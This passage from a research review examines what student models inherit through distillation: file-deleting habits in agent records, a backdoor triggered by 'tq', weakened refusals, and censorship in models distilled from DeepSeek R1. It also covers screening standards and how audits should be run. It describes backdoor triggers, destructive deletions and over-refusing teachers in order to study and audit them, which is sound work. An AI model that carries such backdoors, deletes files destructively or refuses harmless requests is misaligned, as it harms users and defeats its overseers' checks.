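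| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Teacher without the bias | Llama 8B | 20 | 5% | 5% |

The control student's deletion rate rose by 20 points, so about 75 of the 95 points in the first row can be attributed to the teacher's bias. Dang and colleagues interpret the 20-point rise as a slight weakening of the model's original caution. In the shell experiment, the control student's behavior did not change, so nothing needs to be subtracted from that result.

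These figures are rough because the April version used only 20 ambiguous tasks, so each task accounts for five percentage points. The control's rise amounts to four tasks, which chance could explain. In the same-model shell pair, the rise from 5 to 30 percent amounts to five tasks. The April version also reported a 100 percent deletion rate for its Llama 8B student, far above the 35.5 percent in the revision. The revision's figure is the better estimate because it comes from five times as many tasks.

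The transfer from Llama to Qwen is surprising, because number sequences carried little or nothing between different base models. Dang and colleagues conclude that the signal does not depend on a particular model family. At least part of the transfer has a simpler explanation. Unlike a list of numbers, which has no meaning that a different model could pick up, a record of an agent at work shows a procedure that any model can imitate, such as which files to look at first and whether to check before acting. If the deletion-prone teacher also worked hastily on safe tasks, the students may have copied that visible haste rather than a hidden signal. The researchers did not identify which features of the records carried the bias, so both explanations remain open.

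The 8B Llama passed its habits to the 3B model, but the 3B model passed very little back. The study attributes this to the larger teacher's greater capacity. In the shell experiment, however, the small teachers were also less biased to begin with. They chose chmod first in 80 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the large ones, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a teacher's size from the strength of its habit. Companies mostly distil large models into small ones, the direction in which the habit spread most.

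### How much the result depends on the set-up

Students that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, chose a destructive first action in anywhere from 8.8 to 59.8 percent of trials. The 1,500 trials do little to reduce this uncertainty, because repeated trials of one student don't show how a student trained with a different seed would behave. Even the lowest rate is about seven times the baseline, so the evidence that the effect exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

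The training sets were small and came entirely from the biased teacher. A commercial developer would normally mix an agent's records with much other material, which might dilute the habit. But more records from the same teacher might strengthen it, as larger datasets did in some of the work on number sequences. Dang and colleagues leave both possibilities to later experiments, along with how biased a teacher must be before its students pick anything up.

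The study deliberately used teachers with an extreme bias toward deleting files. A developer would notice an agent that deletes something at almost every opportunity. The more realistic risk is a teacher that deletes files only occasionally, and the study has no results for one.

An agent's way of working may carry over to a student even when nobody has planted a habit in the teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 task records from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 from SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on Claude's records. The student took over Claude's full range of actions but relied more heavily on a few of them. The entropy of its actions, a measure of how evenly it spread them, was 0.41 bits lower. Some of the overlap may come from the tools both agents had, and the comparison did not cover harmful habits.

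### Why checking each record can fail

The keyword filter worked as intended, but the student models still learned the habit of deleting files. Developers apply similar filters, as NVIDIA did to the agent transcripts used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra.

A bias can be invisible in every single record and obvious in the whole collection. Suppose that a deletion-prone teacher begins 60 percent of its safe tasks by listing the oldest files, and that an ordinary agent does so in 50 percent. A reviewer who sees one record with this opening, and who at first thinks either source equally likely, can raise the probability of the biased teacher only to

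0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 55%

No reasonable reviewer would reject a record on that basis. But in 1,000 records, the biased teacher would produce about 600 such openings and the ordinary agent about 500. Chance typically shifts each count by only 16, so the two sources are easy to tell apart. Training can pick up the same difference because its small effects add up across records.

Even a more capable reviewer, human or machine, would miss the pattern if it judged records one at a time. To find it, the reviewer would have to know which habit to look for, count how often it appears across the whole collection, and compare that count with records from an unbiased agent. A developer that buys its data may not have those records.

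Other work from 2026 also found data screening unreliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report that researchers who read training sets correctly predicted a side effect in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent, and that a frontier model did so in 86 percent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes many auditing techniques as ineffective on such data.

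Dang and colleagues conclude that preventing this transfer will need "fundamentally new strategies", but the failure of a keyword list is not enough evidence for that. Comparing whole datasets might catch the signal if the students learned from visible haste or carelessness, though the comparison would have to be much finer if the signal is hidden, as it appears to be in number sequences.

### What a duty to screen data would achieve

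A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires providers to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy information" before using it. The standard took effect in November 2025. In its suggested assessment, people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of such information. Automated tools then check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must meet the same test.

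Both pass marks are counts of acceptable items, which the filtered agent records had in abundance. The records would probably have passed even without the keyword filter. The standard's list of risks includes politically prohibited content, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and privacy violations, but deleting a folder does not clearly fall under any risk on the list. Providers must also test what the finished model generates, but that test uses much the same list.

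The European Union relies less on screening. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, lists filtering and cleaning training data first among eight examples of safety measures. Companies that sign it also commit to open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, so they could not rely on a clean dataset alone.

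A duty to screen training data still helps, because it keeps out examples that openly teach harmful behaviour. But a developer could fully comply and still release a student model that destroys files in a third of ambiguous situations. If that agent later caused damage, the screening records would show that the developer had taken care over its data, but they would be poor evidence that the agent was safe.

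### Testing the teacher and the student

Dang and colleagues recommend that developers test how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations before deployment, and monitor agents for unusual actions once they are in use. They also want regulators to require these tests and to make developers disclose which models they distilled from.

Testing the teacher catches the problem early, and one test can protect every student trained on its records. It also indicates what misbehaviour to look for in the students, since the teacher's pattern reappeared in its students in the experiments by Askin and colleagues. Each student still needs its own test, because a test of the teacher cannot predict how bad a student will be. How strongly the pattern reappeared depended on the training data, and two students of one teacher, trained on the same records with different seeds, can behave very differently.

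The test also has to be large enough. If a student destroys something in 8.8 percent of ambiguous tasks, like the mildest one in the study, the chance that it destroys nothing in 20 independent tasks is

(1 − 0.088)²⁰ ≈ 16%

With 100 tasks the chance falls to about one in 10,000. But over that many tasks, even a baseline model that takes destructive actions at a rate of 1.2 percent has a 70 percent chance of taking at least one. A single deletion therefore proves little, so the tester has to compare the student's rate with that of a control.

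These tests found the deletion habit because the researchers had planted it and knew which situations would bring it out. The researchers name covert surveillance and data theft as unsafe behaviours that might transfer differently, and each would need its own set of tasks. A student model that misbehaves only after a trigger could still pass every set. Egan and colleagues warn that behavioural audits and data filters may both miss inherited dispositions, so they examine changes in the weights instead.

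Testing the teacher also requires knowing which model the teacher was. A companion Chinese standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires a provider that collects fine-tuning data from a generative AI service to record that service's provider and version, and the date of collection. With that record, the provider could later test the same version of the teacher, if it is still available. But the standard defines such a service as one offered to the public, so the rule does not clearly cover a teacher that a company built for internal use, such as the one Dang and colleagues built. The standard also recommends checking distillation data for conflicts with human values, but this check is optional in the standard's assessment and covers only the data, not the teacher's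 behaviour.

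## A backdoored teacher and its students

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, unlike a habit of deleting files, which shows up in ambiguous tasks. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built backdoored teachers and studied what their students learned. The rare letter pair "tq" triggered a harmless refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

A student that refuses when its input contains "tq" may have inherited the teacher's backdoor. But it may instead refuse any input containing an odd string of letters, or it may have learned the backdoor from training data that did not come from the teacher. Auditors cannot distinguish these cases by measuring only how often the trigger works.

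### The students and the control strings

The researchers used three model families, with teachers larger than their students. Teachers and students had 3 billion and 0.5 billion weights in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 3 billion and 1 billion in Meta's Llama 3.2, and 4 billion and 1 billion in Google's Gemma 3. In each family, three teachers learned the trigger at a random place in the prompt and three learned it at the end, for a total of 18 teachers.

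Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5 percent) contained the trigger. In practice, the trigger could get into a developer's prompts if some of them come from a source an attacker can influence. The main students trained on their teacher's answers and token probabilities, a mixture of hard-label and soft-label distillation.

Two other kinds of student help separate the teacher's contribution from the data's. Text-only students were trained on the teacher's answers without the probabilities. No-teacher students were trained on the same prompts with answers written by people, except that the researchers put the refusal after the 150 triggered prompts.

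To test a model, the researchers took 120 new instructions and made eight versions of each. One contained the trigger, six contained a control string in the same position (zx, qv, vk, jx, wz or zq), and one had nothing added. Each model answered every version eight times, and an answer counted only if it began with the exact refusal. Selectivity measures how specific the backdoor is to its trigger:

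selectivity = refusal rate on the trigger − mean refusal rate on the six controls

A model that refuses only on "tq" scores 1, and a model that refuses equally often on any string scores 0. When the trigger had a random position, the Qwen teachers refused on 96 percent of triggered prompts and 51 percent of those with a control string, while their students refused on 16 and 19 percent:

teacher: 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45

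student: 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03

These students also refused 12 percent of prompts with nothing added, while their teachers refused 2 percent. The students had become slightly more likely to refuse in general but had not learned to recognise "tq".

### Three outcomes

The table gives averages over three teachers and their main students, with the teacher's figure first in each cell.

| Family and trigger position | Refusals on the trigger | Refusals on the controls | Selectivity |
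|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% → 16.1% | 51.4% → 18.6% | 0.450 → −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% → 47.4% | 38.3% → 28.4% | 0.612 → 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% → 79.2% | 14.1% → 25.5% | 0.858 → 0.537 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% → 95.0% | 99.0% → 43.7% | 0.005 → 0.513 |
| Llama, end | 100% → 96.9% | 70.6% → 5.8% | 0.294 → 0.910 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% → 97.4% | 13.1% → 16.9% | 0.866 → 0.805 |

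In the first row, the backdoor failed to transfer. In the third, it transferred but became broader. The Gemma students still refused on most triggered prompts, but they also refused on the wrong strings almost twice as often as their teachers did. Selectivity fell in both cases, so an auditor needs both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

With the trigger at the end, the Llama students became more precise than their teachers. They kept refusing on "tq" but almost stopped refusing on the controls. The Qwen students also became more precise, though they still refused on 44 percent of the wrong strings. The teachers' initial selectivity explains part of this pattern, since a Qwen teacher with a selectivity of 0.005 had almost none to lose and Gemma's teachers had little room to improve.

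Selectivity fell in all nine pairs with a random trigger and rose in all six Qwen and Llama pairs with the trigger at the end. When the researchers trained two more students for each Qwen and Llama teacher, selectivity always changed in the same direction as before.

A broader backdoor can affect people who have never heard of the trigger. In a further test with Qwen, the trigger was an ordinary sentence asking the model to keep the regulatory climate in mind. The students refused 96 percent of the time when a prompt included it. They also refused 27 percent of the time after sentences about the answer itself, such as a request for a clear explanation, compared with about 7 percent for the teachers. Users often make such requests, so this fault would be a nuisance, but it would also be easier to discover than the teacher's original backdoor.

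### What the student needs from the teacher

The next table compares the selectivity of the three kinds of student. The researchers trained text-only students in just two of the six settings.

| Family and trigger position | Main students | Text-only students | No-teacher students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama, end | 0.910 | – | 0.886 |
| Gemma, end | 0.805 | – | 0.771 |
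| Qwen, random | −0.026 | – | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.537 | – | 0.098 |

When the trigger came at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger in a fixed position gives the student 150 consistent examples, enough for a billion-weight model to learn the rule without a teacher. A trigger at a random position appears in 150 different contexts, and in that case the teacher made a clear difference in both models. With the trigger at the end, the individual Llama teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, yet all their students ended up near 0.91. This supports the explanation, because the students' scores should also have varied if they had copied their teachers' backdoors.

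The Qwen student needed its teacher even when the trigger came at the end. It is the smallest of the three students, so it may lack the capacity to learn the rule from so few examples. However, the model families also differ in their original training and in the size gap between teacher and student, so the experiment cannot show that the student's size is the reason.

Most of what the Qwen teacher contributed was in its text. The share of the gap that text-only students closed was

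(0.398 − 0.013) / (0.513 − 0.013) = 77%

The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusals after the triggered prompts. They differed only in the other 2,850 answers, so the teacher's ordinary, harmless answers must have helped the student learn the backdoor, possibly because a student can imitate a model from its own family more easily than it can people. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teachers' text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. Easier material may leave a small model more capacity to learn the few unusual examples. The researchers did not test this explanation by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

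The data also determined where in a prompt the backdoor worked. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt still refused on 44, 84 and 89 percent of prompts when the researchers moved it to the middle. Their students refused on 85 to 88 percent of prompts with the trigger at the end, but on only 10 to 14 percent with it in the middle. Students trained without a teacher also refused mainly when the trigger was at the end.

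### Students that never saw the trigger

The researchers also trained students on prompts without triggers, and selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both positions. Ordinary backdoors with rare triggers mostly do not transfer when the trigger is absent from the student's data, though attackers can design some that do.

That result depends partly on how the researchers counted refusals. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026) also distilled teachers with a refusal backdoor into students whose training data contained no triggers. Students trained only on the teacher's text refused 1.7 percent of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2 percent for the models before distillation. But students that also received the teacher's probabilities refused up to 46 percent of prompts with an ordinary trigger.

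None of the students' answers contained the exact refusal sentence, because the students paraphrased it. GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was a refusal, detected the paraphrases, and its judgments matched human ones in 98 percent of a sample of 50. Sumit and colleagues, whose students also trained on probabilities, counted only the exact wording, so their near-zero results may leave out some paraphrased refusals.

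The two experiments also differ in their students. The 46 percent came from a student with the same base model as its teacher, while the students that Sumit and colleagues trained without triggers were all smaller than their teachers. In the closest comparison, Mansurov and colleagues trained a smaller student on the teacher's probabilities for answers to ordinary questions and found refusal rates of 6.5 to 27 percent. Most of their results come from a single training run. They also compared triggered prompts only with unchanged ones, so some students may have been reacting to any strange word rather than to the trigger itself. One student refused to write a database query because the trigger, "BadMagic", was not valid in the query language, which an auditor could easily take for a sensible objection.

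A shared base model can help a backdoor transfer even through lists of numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with the trigger and never without it.

### Responsibility for the fault

The teacher still bears some blame for the backdoor, even though some students learned it without a teacher. The researchers had written the refusals into those students' data. In ordinary distillation the teacher writes the answers, and a sound teacher would presumably have answered the 150 triggered prompts normally, leaving the student no backdoor to learn. When the teacher was backdoored but the data had no triggered prompts, the measured backdoor disappeared. So in the main experiment, the backdoor needed both a backdoored teacher and triggered prompts. An attacker who can supply the answers as well as the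 prompts does not need a backdoored teacher.

Suppose one company supplies the teacher, another supplies the prompts, and a third trains the student. Whether the first two are liable for any harm is a legal question, but the student's developer is best placed to find the fault because only it has both the teacher and the prompts. The teacher's supplier may not know which prompts the developer will use, and the supplier of the prompts may not know which model will answer them. The developer could become suspicious without knowing the trigger, because its data would contain about 150 identical refusals of ordinary requests.

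*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries, treats poisoned data and backdoored models as separate risks. The agencies also warn that working with outside suppliers can leave responsibilities unclear, and they advise companies to settle them by contract. A contract that makes one supplier responsible for the model and another for the data would work in many cases, but it would not settle who is responsible for a backdoor that needed both.

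Testing each supplier's data separately can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that training data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data. Even if a supplier truthfully reported that its dataset had passed a test, the developer would still have to test a model trained on the full mixture.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, calls for documenting where the models used in distillation came from. If a teacher turns out to have a backdoor, these records would help to find its students. To trace a student's fault, a developer would also need to record where each prompt came from and who or what wrote each answer.

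A duty based on a model's origin would fit these results poorly. An order to withdraw every student of a backdoored teacher would include the Qwen students that had not learned the backdoor, but miss a Llama model that had learned it from poisoned data without any teacher. A duty to test each model for the backdoor would treat both cases correctly, provided the test could detect it.

### What an audit must compare

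Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and student on the same prompts with the trigger added, with control strings added, and with nothing added. Auditors should try the trigger in several positions, because testing it only in the middle of the prompt would have made the Gemma students look much safer than their teachers. They should also count paraphrased refusals, which a search for exact wording misses. General ability tests can't replace these checks, since Gemma students scored about the same on a standard knowledge test whether or not their training data contained triggered prompts.

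The researchers also recommend training another student on the same prompts without the teacher. This student shows how much of the fault the data can produce by itself, but an auditor must not treat it as a clean baseline. For Llama with the trigger at the end, subtracting its selectivity from the main student's leaves

0.910 − 0.886 = 0.024

That small difference means the teacher added little, but the student still refuses on 97 percent of triggered prompts. The cyber security agencies make the general point that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is also compromised. An auditor needs a reference model trained on data without the triggered examples to check whether the student is safe.

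The results come from small models, one trigger string and one refusal, and may not hold for other hidden behaviours. Sumit and colleagues also knew the trigger because they had chosen it, but an outside auditor would have to guess it. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the trigger phrase.

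## Refusals and political censorship after distillation

A planted backdoor makes a model refuse when it should answer, but developers want most refusals. They train chat models to decline requests for help with things like weapons or malware, and a company that distils a well-behaved teacher may expect the student to decline them too. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), which covers neural networks in general, gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. In language models, whether the student refuses depends heavily on what the training data contains and what the student's base model already does.

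### What a student learns from ordinary tasks

Developers usually distil a model to improve a skill such as mathematics or programming. Questions on these subjects are rarely harmful, so the teacher's answers give the student almost no examples of refusal. Whether the student later declines a harmful request depends mostly on how its base model handled such requests and how much the new training changes that behaviour.

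Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students on correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to science and reasoning questions. The teacher complied with 4.5 percent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. After training on the same answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21 percent and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B with 9 percent. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the teacher complied with 29 percent, Qwen2.5-7B with 49 percent and Granite with 25 percent. The two students' compliance rates differed widely, and Granite was slightly stricter than the teacher on SORRY-Bench, as one would expect if the students' refusals came mainly from their own base models.

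A more general attitude to harm did carry over, whether the teacher tended to risk harm or avoid it. Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios to train two altered versions of the teacher, one inclined to put people at risk to achieve a goal and one inclined to avoid doing so. Both versions answered the same ordinary questions, and students were trained on each version's correct answers. Tang and Yen then gave each model scenarios in which an agent must choose between meeting a business objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

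| Model | Harm-accepting version or its student | Unmodified teacher or its student | Harm-avoiding version or its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Student (Qwen2.5-7B) | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Student (Granite-4.1-8B) | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with students of the unmodified teacher, students of the harm-avoiding teacher gained 13 and 7 points, and students of the harm-accepting teacher lost 15 and 17. So a wanted attitude can transfer through ordinary answers, though in Granite the unwanted one transferred more strongly. A drawback was that the more cautious students also held back more often when only property was at risk. Teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B had a weaker effect and barely changed Granite.

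Tang and Yen found no consistent pattern in how often the students refused harmful requests. This was a weak test of whether students inherit differences in refusal, however, because the two altered Qwen teachers barely differed, complying with 5.5 and 5.0 percent of the HarmBench requests.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did use teachers that differed in their refusals. They weakened a teacher by adding a steering vector to its activations that suppresses refusal, then had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a copy of the original model on those answers, and a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. All the models then faced 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio compares the two increases in unsafe answers:

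τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

For Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, the student gave unsafe answers to 60 percent of the requests, its control to 6, the weakened teacher to 92 and the original teacher to 4:

τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

Meta's Llama-2-7B was more resistant. When its weakened teacher gave unsafe answers 45 percent of the time, the student did so 5 percent of the time, close to the control's 2 percent. The student's rate jumped to 25 percent once the teacher's reached 94 percent. Qwen showed no such threshold, and a teacher at 59 percent produced a student at 25 percent. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training makes it more resistant to the signal. Each teacher and student shared a base model, so the ratios may not apply to other pairs.

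### Training directly on refusals

If a teacher model's ordinary answers contain no refusals, developers can add some to the student's training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in ten languages in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned three smaller student models on its safe responses, then tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was safe, unsafe or unusable. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of these prompts.

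| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only | School mathematics, before → after all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% → 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% → 87.5% |

All three students became less safe in the run shown, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Repeated runs confirmed the decline for Google's Gemma and for Qwen, but Llama's change was well within the range expected by chance. Gemma did almost as badly when the researchers trained all its weights instead of a small adapter. Three larger models, with 13, 12 and 14 billion weights, also became less safe, by 8.4, 6.8 and 0.9 points respectively.

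Zhang and colleagues trace much of the damage to "boundary responses", which made up about a third of o1-mini's answers. In these, o1-mini did more than decline. For example, it discussed contested history or steered a risky role-play towards something harmless. Each answer was safe, but a small student may learn to engage with a dangerous subject without learning where the teacher would have stopped. When the researchers removed the boundary responses and kept only simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, while Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points. The filtered dataset was also smaller, so some of the improvement may come from less training.

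Some of the increase in unsafe answers came from greater fluency. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave unusable answers to 87 percent of the Swahili prompts, so few of its answers could be unsafe. Training made it more coherent in Swahili, even though Swahili was not among the training languages, and its unsafe answers rose about as much as its unusable ones fell.

Filtering did not fix the loss in mathematics. With simple refusals only, Llama scored 61.5 percent, Gemma 55.3 and Qwen 87.7, all well below where they began. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a similar decline in reasoning whenever models learned safe answers from another model family. This included a DeepSeek model whose safety improved by 25.3 percent after training on Qwen3-8B's data. *ThinkSafe* proposes that each model generate its own safe answers instead, which largely preserves its reasoning.

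The type of training can matter more than the subject of the examples. When Tang and Yen tried to repair four of their students with supervised training on a publicly available safety dataset, compliance with harmful requests rose from 7–21 percent to 60–65 percent. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, cut compliance to 7 percent or less using matched prompts. But it didn't erase the teacher's influence. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39 percent of the business scenarios, compared with 52 percent for the student of the unmodified teacher.

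*SafeSteer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from on-policy distillation. Its teacher was steered so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet the students became safer without picking up that excessive caution. So safe behaviour can carry over without the teacher's faults, but a developer cannot assume that adding a safe teacher's answers to the training data will achieve this.

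### Unsafe answers that resemble the base model

Refusals may transfer poorly partly because a student copies the words of a refusal without the reasoning behind it. Deliberative alignment tries to teach the reasoning as well. A teacher model receives a harmful or harmless prompt and a written safety policy, and works through how the policy applies before answering. Another model filters out bad examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the student on the teacher's reasoning and answers, so the student learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

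*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students. The training made students safer. Under an automated attack that keeps rewording its requests, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate fell from 68 to 18 percent, though that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 88 to 68 percent. But safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, yet some were worse than smaller ones at making students safe. Small teachers did more damage to students' general ability. A student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general tests after training on the reasoning of a teacher with 1.5 billion.

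The researchers then retried the prompts that had still produced unsafe answers, eight times each. For many of these prompts, more than half of the new answers were safe, so the students had learned the safe response but did not give it consistently. To see how the failures differed, the researchers ran each answer through both the student and its base model and compared the two models' activations at the last token. The activations were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which means that in the unsafe cases the student was behaving much as it had before the training.

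They also used this to choose between answers, generating eight and keeping the one for which the student and its base model differed most. Across all the pairs, this reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on average, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered mathematics scores by about 8 percent and general knowledge scores by about 11 percent, which are noticeable losses, and the method has to generate eight answers for each one it keeps.

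Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to the base model. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that these answers resemble the base model's behaviour. The training added long safety reasoning, so any answer without it will look more like the base model, whatever caused the omission. A direct test would give the same training to two base models that differ only in their earlier safety training. Still, the explanation fits the other experiments, in which the same teacher data left Granite much stricter than Qwen and hurt Gemma far more than Llama. A developer that cites the teacher's safety tests as evidence that a student is safe leaves out the base model, which may matter most.

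### Released reasoning models

Evaluations of released models cover systems that people use, but they provide weaker evidence about what caused a weakness. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text 20.3 percent of the time, versus 17.7 percent for the chat models. The gap was wider for stereotypes, at 10.5 versus 4.9 percent. The distilled models did better on privacy. When one test showed the models three examples and then tried to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7 percent of the time, versus 96.5 percent for the chat models, partly because they refused more often.

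Distilled models also differ from one another. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tested reasoning models, including several that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model, against attempts to elicit harmful answers. Some resisted well and others failed often.

Distilled models and chat models differ in more than distillation, which makes it hard to blame distillation for a difference in safety. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing ones on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. Meta's chat version of Llama had both supervised training and reinforcement learning from human ratings. If the distilled version of Llama is less safe, it may have learned something bad from R1, or it may have missed the stage in which Meta trained the chat version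 to be safe. The same ambiguity affects the political claim that copied models lack safeguards. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train the same base model on equally long reasoning from a different teacher, or give DeepSeek's distilled models the missing stage and test them again.

### Censorship in the models distilled from R1

Political censorship is easier to trace than general safety, because few American models refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. For 97 percent of the prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused the rest outright.

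The researchers gave the same prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Although DeepSeek trained these models on hundreds of thousands of samples, almost none of R1's censorship carried over to them, and they censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the prompts. R1's own rate on this set is 100 percent because the researchers kept only prompts that it censored. But R1 also censored widely on a fresh set of 2,880 questions, including every question in 66 of 96 subject categories.

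Most of the few censored answers concerned Tiananmen Square. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training data may have included a small number of censored examples, and they tested how many would be enough to make a model censor its answers. They added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. With ten such answers, the model censored 82 percent of new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it censored 95.5 percent. With ten copies of a fixed refusal sentence instead, it censored 98.5 percent. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects that the added examples did not mention.

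So censorship transfers very easily if the training data contains it, and DeepSeek's data evidently contained little. But the count covers only stock answers and refusals, so it might miss a slanted answer that the model reasoned its way to. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) examined the internals of models distilled from R1 and found an additional form of censorship, which they call "thought suppression". The two findings are compatible, since a model can have an internal mechanism for censorship that few prompts activate. Some of the censorship in the Qwen-based students might also come from their base model, because Qwen's own web chatbot censors similar subjects.

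### CTGT's null result

In July 2026 the American company CTGT used a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, announced the results on the forum Hacker News under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

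To separate political censorship from general caution, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for the Chinese subjects and their counterparts differed by 45 points, about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. Every student's gap was within one point of its base model's.

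CTGT has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models to financial firms, and Gorlla told Semafor that such firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT's current products do not use Chinese models, but the result would make it easier to sell products that do. The company has also discussed the work with US officials, who are debating how to handle Chinese models. But it published the prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

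The result makes it hard to defend the claim that any distillation from a Chinese model imports its politics. But teacher and student had different base models, the data avoided the subject, and there was very little of it, so the result cannot show which of these conditions prevented the transfer. A critic in the forum discussion quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 220 training prompts, 176 on-policy examples and 181 supervised ones. The owl experiments used about 10,000 examples, and Tang and Yen used thousands of questions to transfer an attitude to harm between different base models. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that social bias from a deliberately biased teacher reached students through harmless-looking text and even computer code. Another critic called the absence of sensitive material "a very big disclaimer". Gorlla replied that companies mostly distil models for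 narrow tasks like this one, and that the result is relevant to them.

A null result also has limited precision. If the teacher's 45 points are seven standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 6.5 points. Should a student's score be equally uncertain, a shift of up to

2 × 6.5 = 13 points

would not reach statistical significance, and that is over a quarter of the teacher's gap. The true margin may be much narrower, because student and base model answered the same questions. But "no significant transfer" means only that any transfer was smaller than the test could detect, and a developer who wants to rule out a slight slant needs to know that limit.

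A student that matches its base model may still be biased. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that compared American models' answers in Chinese and in English. Raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet. A student built on such a model could give slanted answers in Chinese without having learned them from a Chinese teacher model.

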